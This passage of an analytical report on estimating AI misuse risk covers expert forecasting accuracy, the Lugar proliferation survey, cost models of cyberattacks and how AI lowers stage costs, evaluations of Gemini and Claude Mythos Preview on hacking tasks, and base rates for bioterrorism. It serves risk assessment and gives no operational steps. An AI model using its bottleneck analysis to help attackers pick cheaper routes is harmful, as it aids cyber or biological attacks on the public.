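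Together, the two surveys suggest that experts underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate practical help. There is more evidence that they underestimate benchmark progress. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the first questions turned out. Four of these questions were about AI. Three covered benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was about when AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, domain experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and superforecasters had assigned 9.7%.

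The evidence for the overestimate comes from a single trial. Part of the error came from overestimating novices, since respondents also expected too many of them to succeed without language models. Some respondents may also have overcorrected after several surprises on benchmarks. The pattern is still plausible, because benchmarks don't measure how well a person can act on a model's answer. If it holds more widely, experts will tend to rank misuse that needs hands-on work too high and misuse that a model can carry out by itself too low, as participants in the London workshop apparently did with cyberattacks.

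### Experts and superforecasters

By the time of the Institute's report, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table lists some of these questions alongside the laboratory trial. "Domain experts" in the trial rows means the biosecurity experts and virologists together.

| Question | Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI's Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Happened | 2.3% | 8.6% |
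| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $7.50/kg | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |
| Novices' success, internet only | 6.6% | 8% | 20% |
| Novices' success with language models | 5.2% | 16% | 40% |

In every row, the domain experts predicted more progress from their technology or better performance from novices than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on everything else, which may help explain why the two groups tied overall. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. To choose between experts and superforecasters, an evaluator would need to know whether the field is about to move faster or slower than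 most people expect, which is usually what the evaluator is asking the forecasters.

Individual forecasters in neither group beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. Organisers of a misuse ranking could run the same check by comparing the experts' ranking with a simple one, such as kinds of crime ordered by last year's recorded losses.

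Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. They also report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, barely changed either group's views.

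### The Lugar Survey

A much older survey asked directly for the probabilities of rare attacks. In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 replied. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports their estimates for the following ten years.

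| Type | Event in the question | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological | A terrorist attack with a dirty bomb that "affects a major portion of a city" | 40% | 39.8% |

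The questions differ more than they appear to in the table. The nuclear question covers governments as well as terrorists, while the other three cover only terrorists. A dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material, could count even if it killed no one. The survey ranked the attacks by likelihood, and a ranking by expected harm could be quite different.

Readers soon overlooked these details. In a review of works that cite the survey, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list a headline that announced a 70% chance of nuclear terrorism within a decade, but Lugar had given 70% as the upper end of the combined risk from all four types.

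The experts' median for a radiological attack was twice their median for a nuclear or biological one, but the averages were much closer. Some of the high answers may have meant "I don't know". In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) found that about 21% of the ten-year radiological answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 6% in the band below and 1% in the band above. They suspect that many of these people simply answered 50%.

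The chemical median looks like a misprint. It is the same as the five-year figure, even though the average rose from 20.1% to 30.5%. Booker and colleagues counted only 35 of the 80 answers below 20% in the survey's chart, so the median must have been at least 20%, which means chemical attacks no longer rank last.

### Scoring the survey to 2015

Nobody carried out a nuclear attack, a mass-casualty biological attack or a large dirty-bomb attack in the ten years after the survey. Chemical attacks are harder to score. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq blew up a series of trucks carrying chlorine, killing dozens of people, though the blasts probably caused most of the deaths. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, while Syria and Russia blamed rebels. Most of the evidence suggests the army was responsible, in which case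 the attack was not terrorism in the survey's sense. Booker and colleagues count no qualifying attack of any type since 2005, a fair reading of the survey's wording but not the only one.

On that count, the experts' level looks too high, though one decade is weaker evidence than it seems. If their averages were right and the four risks were independent, the chance of a decade with none of the attacks was

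(1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.326) × (1 − 0.305) × (1 − 0.398) ≈ 0.20

A sceptic who had given each attack a 2% chance would have put the chance of no attack during the decade at 92%. A decade without an attack was between four and five times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under the experts'. The evidence for the sceptic is stronger over twenty years. If the experts' five-year averages had applied to each of the four five-year periods up to 2025, the chance of no attack would have been only about 2%.

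Booker and colleagues judge the experts more harshly, arguing that the great majority should have given answers below about 10%. Their own calculations don't support so strict a limit. If an expert had correctly given one type of attack a 15% chance in each five-year period, there would still have been a 52% chance of no such attack in twenty years.

The experts' ranking is almost impossible to score. The four types of attack make six pairs, and if none of the attacks happened, every pair is a tie. If only a chemical attack happened, the three pairs that include chemical can be scored. On average, the experts correctly ranked chemical above nuclear but wrongly ranked it below biological and radiological, so they got one of the three pairs right. The survey's score therefore depends on whether the scorer counts Ghouta or the chlorine bombs.

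Counting Ghouta would also mean scoring the experts on a question Lugar had not asked. Syria is more useful as an example of a gap in the list. A government probably carried out the decade's deadliest chemical attack, but the chemical question left governments out, and better probabilities from the experts could not have corrected that omission.

Several people have tried to explain the high estimates. Michael Krepon, who had answered the survey, revisited it in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) and quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who thought the people interested in the question are those inclined to worry about it. The journalist Carl Bialik had argued in 2005 that experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. Both explanations would apply equally well to surveys of AI misuse.

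### When experts get the order right

Long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation give a more favourable picture. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The score splits into two parts that correspond roughly to level and order:

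Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − xₖ)² + (1/N) Σ nₖxₖ(1 − xₖ)

N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is the number of times the forecaster gave the probability fₖ, and xₖ is the share of those events that happened. The part containing fₖ is called calibration, and it is small when, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The remainder, called refinement, is small when the forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't.

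Suppose two of ten possible attacks take place. One analyst gave those two 60% and the other eight 30%. Her calibration is poor, at 0.104, but her refinement is a perfect 0, so her Brier score is 0.104. Another analyst gave all ten 20%. His calibration is perfect, but his refinement is 0.16, and so is his Brier score. She scores better, and only her forecasts are any use for ranking. (Refinement alone would not reveal a forecaster who had the order exactly backwards. That mistake shows up as terrible calibration.)

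On proliferation, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. Nearly all of the difference came from refinement, at 0.032 against 0.054, so the specialists were mainly better at distinguishing higher-risk countries from lower-risk ones. They overestimated the risk, but by less than the others did. When specialists gave an event more than a 50% chance, it failed to happen in 23% of cases, compared with 45% for the others. These results count against Bialik's explanation, at least for proliferation.

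Specialists had no such advantage on changes to national borders, where they scored 0.097 and the others 0.092. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy also fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues stress that the study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them specialists in proliferation. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance.

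The specialists may have succeeded partly because countries that might acquire nuclear weapons differ in visible ways, such as whether they have a weapons programme. Some ways of misusing AI differ just as visibly. For example, a fraud investigator can see which scams criminals already run and how much they earn. Experts ranking attacks that nobody has attempted have much less evidence, which puts them closer to the position of Lugar's respondents.

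### How little a quiet year proves

Williams and colleagues' experts put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3% in one scenario and 1.5% in another. A factor of five is a large difference for a ranking, but a year without an epidemic barely distinguishes the two estimates. Such a year has a probability of 99.7% under the lower estimate and 98.5% under the higher, so it favours the lower by a ratio of only 1.012. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 247 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one.

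In a similar illustration, Booker and colleagues treated the spread of experts' answers in the Lugar Survey as a starting belief about nuclear attack, then updated it on the fact that none had occurred. The average ten-year probability fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

A single event can also ruin a good forecasting record on rare events. In 1997, Tetlock's proliferation specialists put the risk of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, while the other forecasters said 18%. No war came, and on their 10-year and 25-year forecasts the specialists scored 0.01 and the others 0.06 (lower is better). Had a war broken out before 2007, the specialists would have done worse, scoring 0.85 to the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions. It can't make up for the lack of events, but it heavily penalizes forecasters for dismissing something that then happens. If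 an epidemic occurred, forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% would get similar Brier scores (0.99 and 0.97) but logarithmic scores of 5.8 and 4.2.

Organisers can get evidence sooner by also asking about smaller, more common events on the same route. If Lugar had asked about terrorist attacks of any size, the chlorine bombs in Iraq would have counted as chemical attacks within three years. No terrorist is known to have exploded a dirty bomb during the decade. On that evidence, the experts probably ranked chemical and radiological attacks in the wrong order.

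## Modelling what an attack costs the attacker

Neither tests nor forecasts have settled how many people will attempt each misuse route. SaferAI's nine cyber models took the number of attackers from crime records and expert estimates. An analyst can also try to work it out from attackers' incentives, as the economist Gary Becker did for crime in general in 1968. In a simple version of the model, an attacker takes a route only if

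pG > C + qF

where p is the probability of success, G is the gain from success, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught and F is the attacker's loss if that happens. The route must also pay better than anything else the attacker could do, including honest work.

Suppose an attack has three stages that cost $70,000, $20,000 and $10,000, its expected gain (pG) is $50,000, and the risk of punishment is negligible. (These figures are invented.) The attack costs $100,000, so nobody who wants money attempts it. If AI cuts the cost of the last stage by 90%, the total falls to $91,000 and the attack still has an expected loss of $41,000. The same percentage cut to the first stage reduces the total to $37,000, which gives an expected profit of $13,000. AI therefore makes more difference at the bottleneck, but an evaluator who measured only how well it performs each stage would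 score the two improvements the same.

More generally, if a stage accounts for a share w of the total cost and AI saves a fraction s of it, the total falls by the fraction ws. The attack begins to pay when

ws > 1 − pG/C

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.5, so making a single stage free with AI would make the attack profitable only if that stage accounted for more than half the cost. But if the expected gain were $95,000, the right-hand side would be 0.05, and a 90% saving on the cheapest stage would be enough. Analysts therefore need to know how far each attack is from being profitable as well as where its bottleneck lies.

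A cheap stage can also be the bottleneck if it usually fails. If the $10,000 stage works 20% of the time and AI raises that to 60%, the expected gain triples to $150,000 and the attack becomes profitable even though it costs the same. AI may also help attackers avoid punishment. If an attacker has a 10% chance of losing $400,000, halving that chance cuts the expected loss by $20,000.

### Estimating the cost of each stage

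Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this reasoning in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They used these and other records of attacks to choose seven types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The types were phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of traffic, two kinds of attack on websites, and attacks that use previously unknown flaws. The team compares this list to the basket of goods used to measure inflation, and hopes that repeatedly estimating the cost of the same attacks will show where AI is making them cheaper.

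To find the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated the cost of repeating thirteen damaging attacks from 2010 onwards. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI, and the researchers priced that person's time at $500,000 a year. Each expert took two attacks, so seven attacks had two estimates and six had only one, which a second expert reviewed. A stage counted as a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

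| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tools (weaponization) | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Gathering information (reconnaissance) | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Achieving the aim, such as taking data | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Controlling the machines remotely | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
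| Installing the software | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

One case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, accounts for most of the $525,000. Without it, the average cost of achieving the aim falls to $16,500, and that stage drops from first to fifth in dollar cost. Its share of the cost falls only from 17.6% to 11%. The shares are the better guide because one very expensive attack can't dominate them in the same way.

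The assumed salary does not change each stage's share of the total cost, since it multiplies the cost of every stage equally, but it does affect whether an attack is profitable. A gang whose members would work for $50,000 a year faces a tenth of the estimated cost, so it could profit from attacks that look unprofitable at Google's salaries.

A more serious problem is that all thirteen attacks took place, so somebody was willing to bear the cost of each one. A saving could matter most for attacks that have so far been too expensive for everyone, and those leave no cases to study. The experts also priced each attack as a single project, but attackers can reuse their tools. In the invented example, if the $70,000 stage produces a tool that works repeatedly, each further attack costs $30,000 and brings in $50,000. An attacker who plans four attacks spends $190,000 to gain $200,000, which is a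 profit even without AI.

Stage costs are more useful when an analyst combines them with an estimate of how much of each stage AI can do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes this for a similar set of major attacks, with one or two experts estimating the costs for each. Given the average shares in the table, an AI system that automated half of weaponization and half of reconnaissance would cut the cost of an attack by about 28%, while automating half of installation would cut it by 1.6%. These are upper limits, because somebody still has to check the AI's work.

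### How long a ranking of stages lasts

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% in operational security (mainly avoiding detection and identification), 30% in writing malware, 11% in gathering information and 6.25% in exploiting vulnerabilities. The team concluded that AI would mostly help attackers work faster and at larger scale, and argued that evaluators were concentrating on exploitation and overlooking evasion.

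The evidence for that order was thin even in March 2025. The percentages are consistent with six successes in 15 operational security challenges and one in 16 exploitation challenges. (Adding three in ten for malware and one in nine for gathering information accounts for all 50 challenges and all 11 successes.) The 95% Wilson intervals are 20% to 64% for operational security and 1% to 28% for exploitation. If the exploitation challenges were harder on average, part of the gap would reflect the choice of challenges.

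The scores are now out of date. By November 2025, Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in a benchmark inspired by the same framework, though they may not have been the same 12 as before. The model solved none of the 13 challenges in a second, harder set.

The largest change came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result is better evidence about attacks on weakly defended companies than on well-defended ones.

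Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was modestly better still.

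*The AI Security Landscape* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there was a jump. It points out that researchers had predicted a score of 87% on a software engineering benchmark by early 2026, and that Mythos scored only slightly higher, at 93%. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's finding, because the benchmark tests general programming rather than exploitation, and a model can't beat a forecast of 87% by much when the maximum is 100%.

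Mythos Preview may also be much better at finding flaws, but this is less certain. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. In curl, which has been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four false ones. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage lies more in producing fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. That could still lower an attacker's costs considerably, because a person would otherwise have to check each suspected flaw.

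Exploitation was the weakest of the four skills in Google's test, but thirteen months later it was the skill in which the leading model had most clearly improved. A ranking of stages by AI's ability therefore probably lasts less than a year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts openly available models four to eight months behind the leading ones, which gives defenders some extra time before every attacker has the same help. Rankings by the cost of human work should last longer because they describe work done without AI, but they also become less useful as AI takes over the expensive stages.

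In the invented example, once AI has cut the first stage from $70,000 to $7,000, the $20,000 stage accounts for more than half of the remaining cost. With Google's average shares, a 90% saving on weaponization would reduce its share of the new total to about 5%, too little to count as a bottleneck, and raise reconnaissance's to 28%. An evaluator who kept testing weaponization would be measuring progress on a stage that no longer held attackers back.

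### Substitution

Analysts can't judge routes one at a time, because an attacker takes a route only if no other route pays better. Suppose the attacker in the example could also commit fraud, for a profit of $8,000 without AI and $9,000 with it. Without AI, the attacker chooses fraud because intrusion loses money. With AI, intrusion earns $13,000, so the attacker switches. AI therefore makes fraud more profitable but less common, at least among attackers who can do either.

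Substitution also reduces the benefit of a safeguard. If each intrusion costs victims $300,000 and each fraud costs them $20,000, stopping the model from helping with intrusion saves $280,000 per attacker rather than $300,000, because the attacker goes back to fraud. If the attacker's second choice did more damage than the first, the safeguard would increase the total harm. A ranking that gives each route's total harm can't show this, because the value of blocking a route depends on which route the attacker would take next.

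Not every attacker can switch methods easily. A fraudster who writes convincing messages may not know how to attack a network, and learning would take time and effort. AI probably makes switching easier by reducing that effort. If so, data on how often criminals changed methods in the past will understate how often they do so now.

### Fixed probabilities and adversaries who respond

A long dispute over bioterrorism concerned the same problem. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a risk assessment that ranked 28 biological agents. The assessment used an event tree, a diagram of the possible sequences from a terrorist group's first decision to the final casualties. Experts assigned a probability to each branch, including the terrorists' choices of target and agent. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*,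 explain that the tree treated those choices as chance events, like earthquakes or equipment failures.

The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), an outside review that DHS had requested, found mathematical mistakes, needless complexity and a poor model of terrorists' behaviour. Its final chapter, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, objects that the probabilities of terrorists' decisions did not depend on how much damage each attack would do. The chapter advises against using the assessment for decisions until DHS corrects the faults.

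Treating attack probabilities as fixed can overstate the value of a defence, because attackers can switch to a different attack. In an invented example, one attack would do $100 million of damage and another $80 million, and experts put their probabilities at 70% and 30%, so expected damage is $94 million. A new defence cuts the damage from the first attack to $20 million. If the probabilities stay fixed, expected damage falls to $38 million, and the defence appears to save $56 million. But an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible, and who can see the defence, would switch from the first attack to the second. Damage would then fall from $100 million to $80 million, a saving of only $20 million. If the defence costs $40 million, it is worth buying according to the first calculation but not the second.

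The reviewers proposed three ways to calculate terrorists' choices instead of asking experts for their probabilities. One was a decision tree in which the attacker picks the most damaging option at each choice, and another was a game-theoretic model. The third was an optimisation in three steps:

minₓ maxₐ minₘ [damage(x, a) − mitigation(x, a, m)]

The defender chooses defences x to minimise the damage from the worst attack. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack a that does the most damage. The defender then responds with measures m, such as distributing vaccine, but can use only what x provides. The defender therefore plans for the worst attack that remains possible, without needing to know how likely it is.

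Parnell and colleagues, who had all served on the review committee, defended its criticism with an analogy. Before September 2001, experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to aircraft as weapons. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. The analogy is less convincing than the committee's main argument, which is that the probabilities in an event tree don't change when the attacker has a reason to change plans. Any plan described in enough detail is improbable in advance, and an event tree accounts for this by adding up the risk from many such plans.

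In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) objected that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It also argued that the proposed models assume terrorists know which choices will cause the most damage, although the US government can't always predict this even with its own sophisticated models. The relevant quantity is the damage terrorists expect, and nobody has good data on that. DHS added that a simpler analysis run in parallel had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This is only modest support, since two analyses by the same department can easily share mistakes.

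Both sides had a stake in the dispute. According to DHS, the committee's chair, Gregory Parnell, had been presenting the decision tree at conferences as the best solution, and another member, Gerald Brown, was an author of the optimisation model. DHS relied on a poll of experts that it had requested from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. The poll found the field divided. DHS later promised to adopt the recommendations it considered credible, substantiated and actionable.

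The argument resumed when Ezell, von Winterfeldt and others defended probabilistic analysis in a 2010 article. Brown and Cox replied with several examples, one of which concerns substitution directly. A defender's records show that 46% of type A attacks succeed and 11% of type B, so A looks like the weak point. The attackers know that the records mix two groups:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
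|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B succeeds more often for both groups. Type A looks easier only because the elite attackers usually choose it. If the defender strengthens protection against A and every attacker switches to B at the success rates in the table, the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

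The example proves that a ranking based on past success rates can be backwards, but its prediction depends on a strong assumption. Elite attackers tried B only 11 times in 1,011 attacks, which would be strange if it worked 91% of the time and cost the same as A. Perhaps B is much more expensive, or they try it only on unusually easy targets. Either way, they would not all switch, or would succeed less often if they did. The defender needs to know the attackers' costs, which the table doesn't include.

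Ezell complained that no one had shown that such toy examples work at the scale of real terrorism analysis. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample can't show how often real rankings are wrong for this reason.

Their practical advice was to hedge. They extended the first section's example, in which plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B 60%, by supposing that success with either would kill a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting deaths to 200,000. If the attacker can't learn more, heavy protection against B saves an expected 540,000 lives and light protection against both saves 480,000. If the attacker can check in advance whether B would work, protecting against both saves 576,000 and protecting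 only against B saves 540,000. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn therefore risks an expected 60,000 extra deaths by protecting against both plans and 36,000 by protecting only against B, so hedging is not automatically better.

The committee was right that attack probabilities should change when defences do, and DHS was right that attackers make mistakes about what will work. A standard formula from economics, the logit model, allows for both:

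P(route i) = exp(vᵢ / s) / Σ exp(vⱼ / s)

Here vᵢ is the profit from route i, and s measures how much mistakes and personal tastes influence the choice. In the substitution example, intrusion paid $13,000 and fraud $9,000. If s is $1,000, 98% of attackers choose intrusion, but if s is $20,000, only 55% do. For common crimes, an analyst could estimate s from how offenders reacted to past changes in security. Bioterrorism has too few cases for this, so s would be one more expert judgement.

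### Where cost models fail

Many attackers do not want money. Somebody who makes sexual images of a former partner may want revenge, and a state may want intelligence at almost any price. In principle G can include such gains, but nobody can observe them. Mass Transit's *Research Points to Improved Terrorist Prediction Models* (2015) describes a study by Sumitra Sri Bhashyam and Gilberto Montibeller, who argue that emotional factors drive terrorists' choices of target and method and that existing models reflect these factors poorly. Costs still matter to such attackers because they have budgets. A group with $40,000 could not afford the $100,000 attack, however much it hated its target, but it could afford the $37,000 version. For these attackers, the useful question is whether AI makes the attack affordable, which requires estimating their resources but not their motives.

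Even when attackers want money, analysts rarely know how much the attackers expect to make. In the example, AI changes the decision only if the expected gain is between $37,000 and $100,000, because a smaller gain wouldn't cover the cost of the attack even with AI, and a larger one would cover it without AI. An estimate of $30,000 to $120,000 wouldn't settle whether AI changes the decision. The attacker's gain is also a poor measure of the harm. A gang that shuts down a hospital for a $50,000 ransom may cause millions of dollars of damage, so a ranking by expected harm needs a separate estimate of what victims lose.

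Prices can also change faster than analysts can update their cost models. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, for each attempt on the simulated network. With three successes in ten attempts, a success takes about 333 million tokens on average. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours, which costs about $5,000 at the salary Google assumed. At a hypothetical price of $30 per million tokens, the AI would cost $10,000 per success, twice as much as the person, assuming the person always succeeds. At a hypothetical $3, it would cost $1,000. A tenfold fall in price would therefore make the AI cheaper than the person even if the model did not improve.

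Gains can fall as well. If AI lets ten times as many criminals steal the same kind of data, the price of that data will probably drop and victims will spend more on protection. A model that keeps G fixed would then predict too many new attackers, and its error would be largest for the routes that AI makes cheapest.

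## Borrowing base rates from historical analogues

Cost models depend on attackers' gains and motives, which analysts can rarely observe. Analysts can instead borrow a rate from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the misuse route. They divide the number of events by the number of opportunities for them, then adjust the result for whatever has changed. To estimate how often gangs with AI will extort hospitals, for example, they could divide the number of ransomware attacks on hospitals last year by the number of hospitals, then raise the figure to allow for AI.

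SaferAI borrowed base rates from historical analogues for the baselines in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and cybercrime is common enough for this to work. A narrower reference class resembles the misuse route more closely but contains fewer cases, and for some of the most feared routes it contains none.

### Estimating a rate from no events

Suppose nobody has carried out a certain attack in the past 20 years. The observed frequency is zero, but using zero as the estimate would mean that the attack is impossible. It would also stay at zero however much the analyst multiplied it to allow for AI. The usual solution is to combine the record with a prior, which is a belief about the rate before seeing the record:

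annual probability = (k + a) / (n + a + b)

Here n is the number of years in the record and k is the number of years with an attack. The prior supplies a and b, which work like imaginary years with and without an attack. Laplace's rule sets both to 1, so 20 years without an attack give 1/22, or 4.5%. The Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5, which gives 0.5/21, or 2.4%. An analyst whose initial guess was 1%, and who gives it the weight of 50 years of evidence (a = 0.5, b = 49.5), gets 0.7%. The rule of three, also used for the laboratory trials, gives an upper bound of about 15%.

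These figures are all calculated correctly, but the highest is about 20 times the lowest. Laplace's rule starts by treating every annual rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which is a strange assumption for a catastrophe. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on very low and very high rates, but its starting average is 50%, the same as for Laplace's rule. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate rather than a best guess.

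Even if every route gets the same formula, the ranking still depends on the length of each record and on how the routes are divided. Under Laplace's rule, a route that has gone 20 years without an attack gets a 4.5% annual chance of one, and a route that has gone 50 years gets 1.9%, so the first ranks higher because its record is shorter. If one team instead reports the Jeffreys estimate for the first route (2.4%) and another reports the upper bound for the second (6%), the order reverses. Splitting a route into variants also inflates its estimate. If ten variants have each gone 20 years without an attack, each gets 4.5%, which adds up to 0.45 attacks a year, ten times the estimate for the undivided route.

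### Biological attacks by non-state groups

Biological terrorism is a good test of the method because researchers have counted its cases carefully and still disagree about the risk. The main public database belongs to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals, mostly with ideological motives. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, including 28 with biological agents.

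In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found 19 deaths in 123 biological events up to 2020, so no single event can have killed 100 people. Across terrorism as a whole, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Going Viral* reports that only 38 of more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2019 involved biological weapons.

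The table applies Laplace's rule to four reference classes to estimate the rate of biological attacks that kill at least 100 people. None of the classes contains a known case.

| Reference class | Cases | Cases per year | Chance per case | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorist attacks, 1970–2019 | 200,000 | 4,000 | 1 in 200,002 | 0.020 |
| Biological plots and attacks, 1990–2024 | 132 | 3.8 | 1 in 134 | 0.028 |
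| Biological attacks and attempts, 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 | 1 in 30 | 0.027 |
| Calendar years, 1990–2024 | 35 | 1 | 1 in 37 | 0.027 |

The similar values in the final column are an artefact of the calculation, not agreement between independent methods. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary attack to each class, and the calculation spreads that attack over 50 years in the top row and 35 in the others. The thousands of real cases in the top row have almost no effect on the result.

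The choice of reference class matters more when the analyst adjusts for AI. If AI only helps people who already attempt biological attacks, it would affect 0.8 attempts a year. But if it persuaded even 1% of the terrorists behind the 4,000 yearly attacks to try biology instead, there would be 40 more attempts a year, about 50 times the recorded rate. There is little sign of such a shift in the record. Binder reports that of 32 abandoned plots in the START database, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons.

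Long averages can also hide a trend. The START database averages 17 events a year, but no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, which is a poison made by a living organism and cannot spread from person to person. An analyst interested in epidemics could therefore reasonably start from a rate of attempts much lower than 0.8 a year.

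### Competing readings of Aum Shinrikyo

Because there are so few serious cases, one group, Aum Shinrikyo, strongly influences how analysts think about this route. Aum was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive known outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

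Between 1990 and 1993, members of Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released material that they believed to be deadly, but apparently harmed no one. Some accidentally exposed themselves and stayed healthy. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

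One reading of Aum Shinrikyo's failure is that if a group this rich failed, almost any group would. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that mass-casualty bioterrorism may be far harder than people often suggest, but adds that a paranoid and fantasy-prone cult is a poor setting for sound scientific judgement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, finds that the intangible factors that held back large state programmes also held back Aum, and that secrecy further limits how knowledge spreads within a programme.

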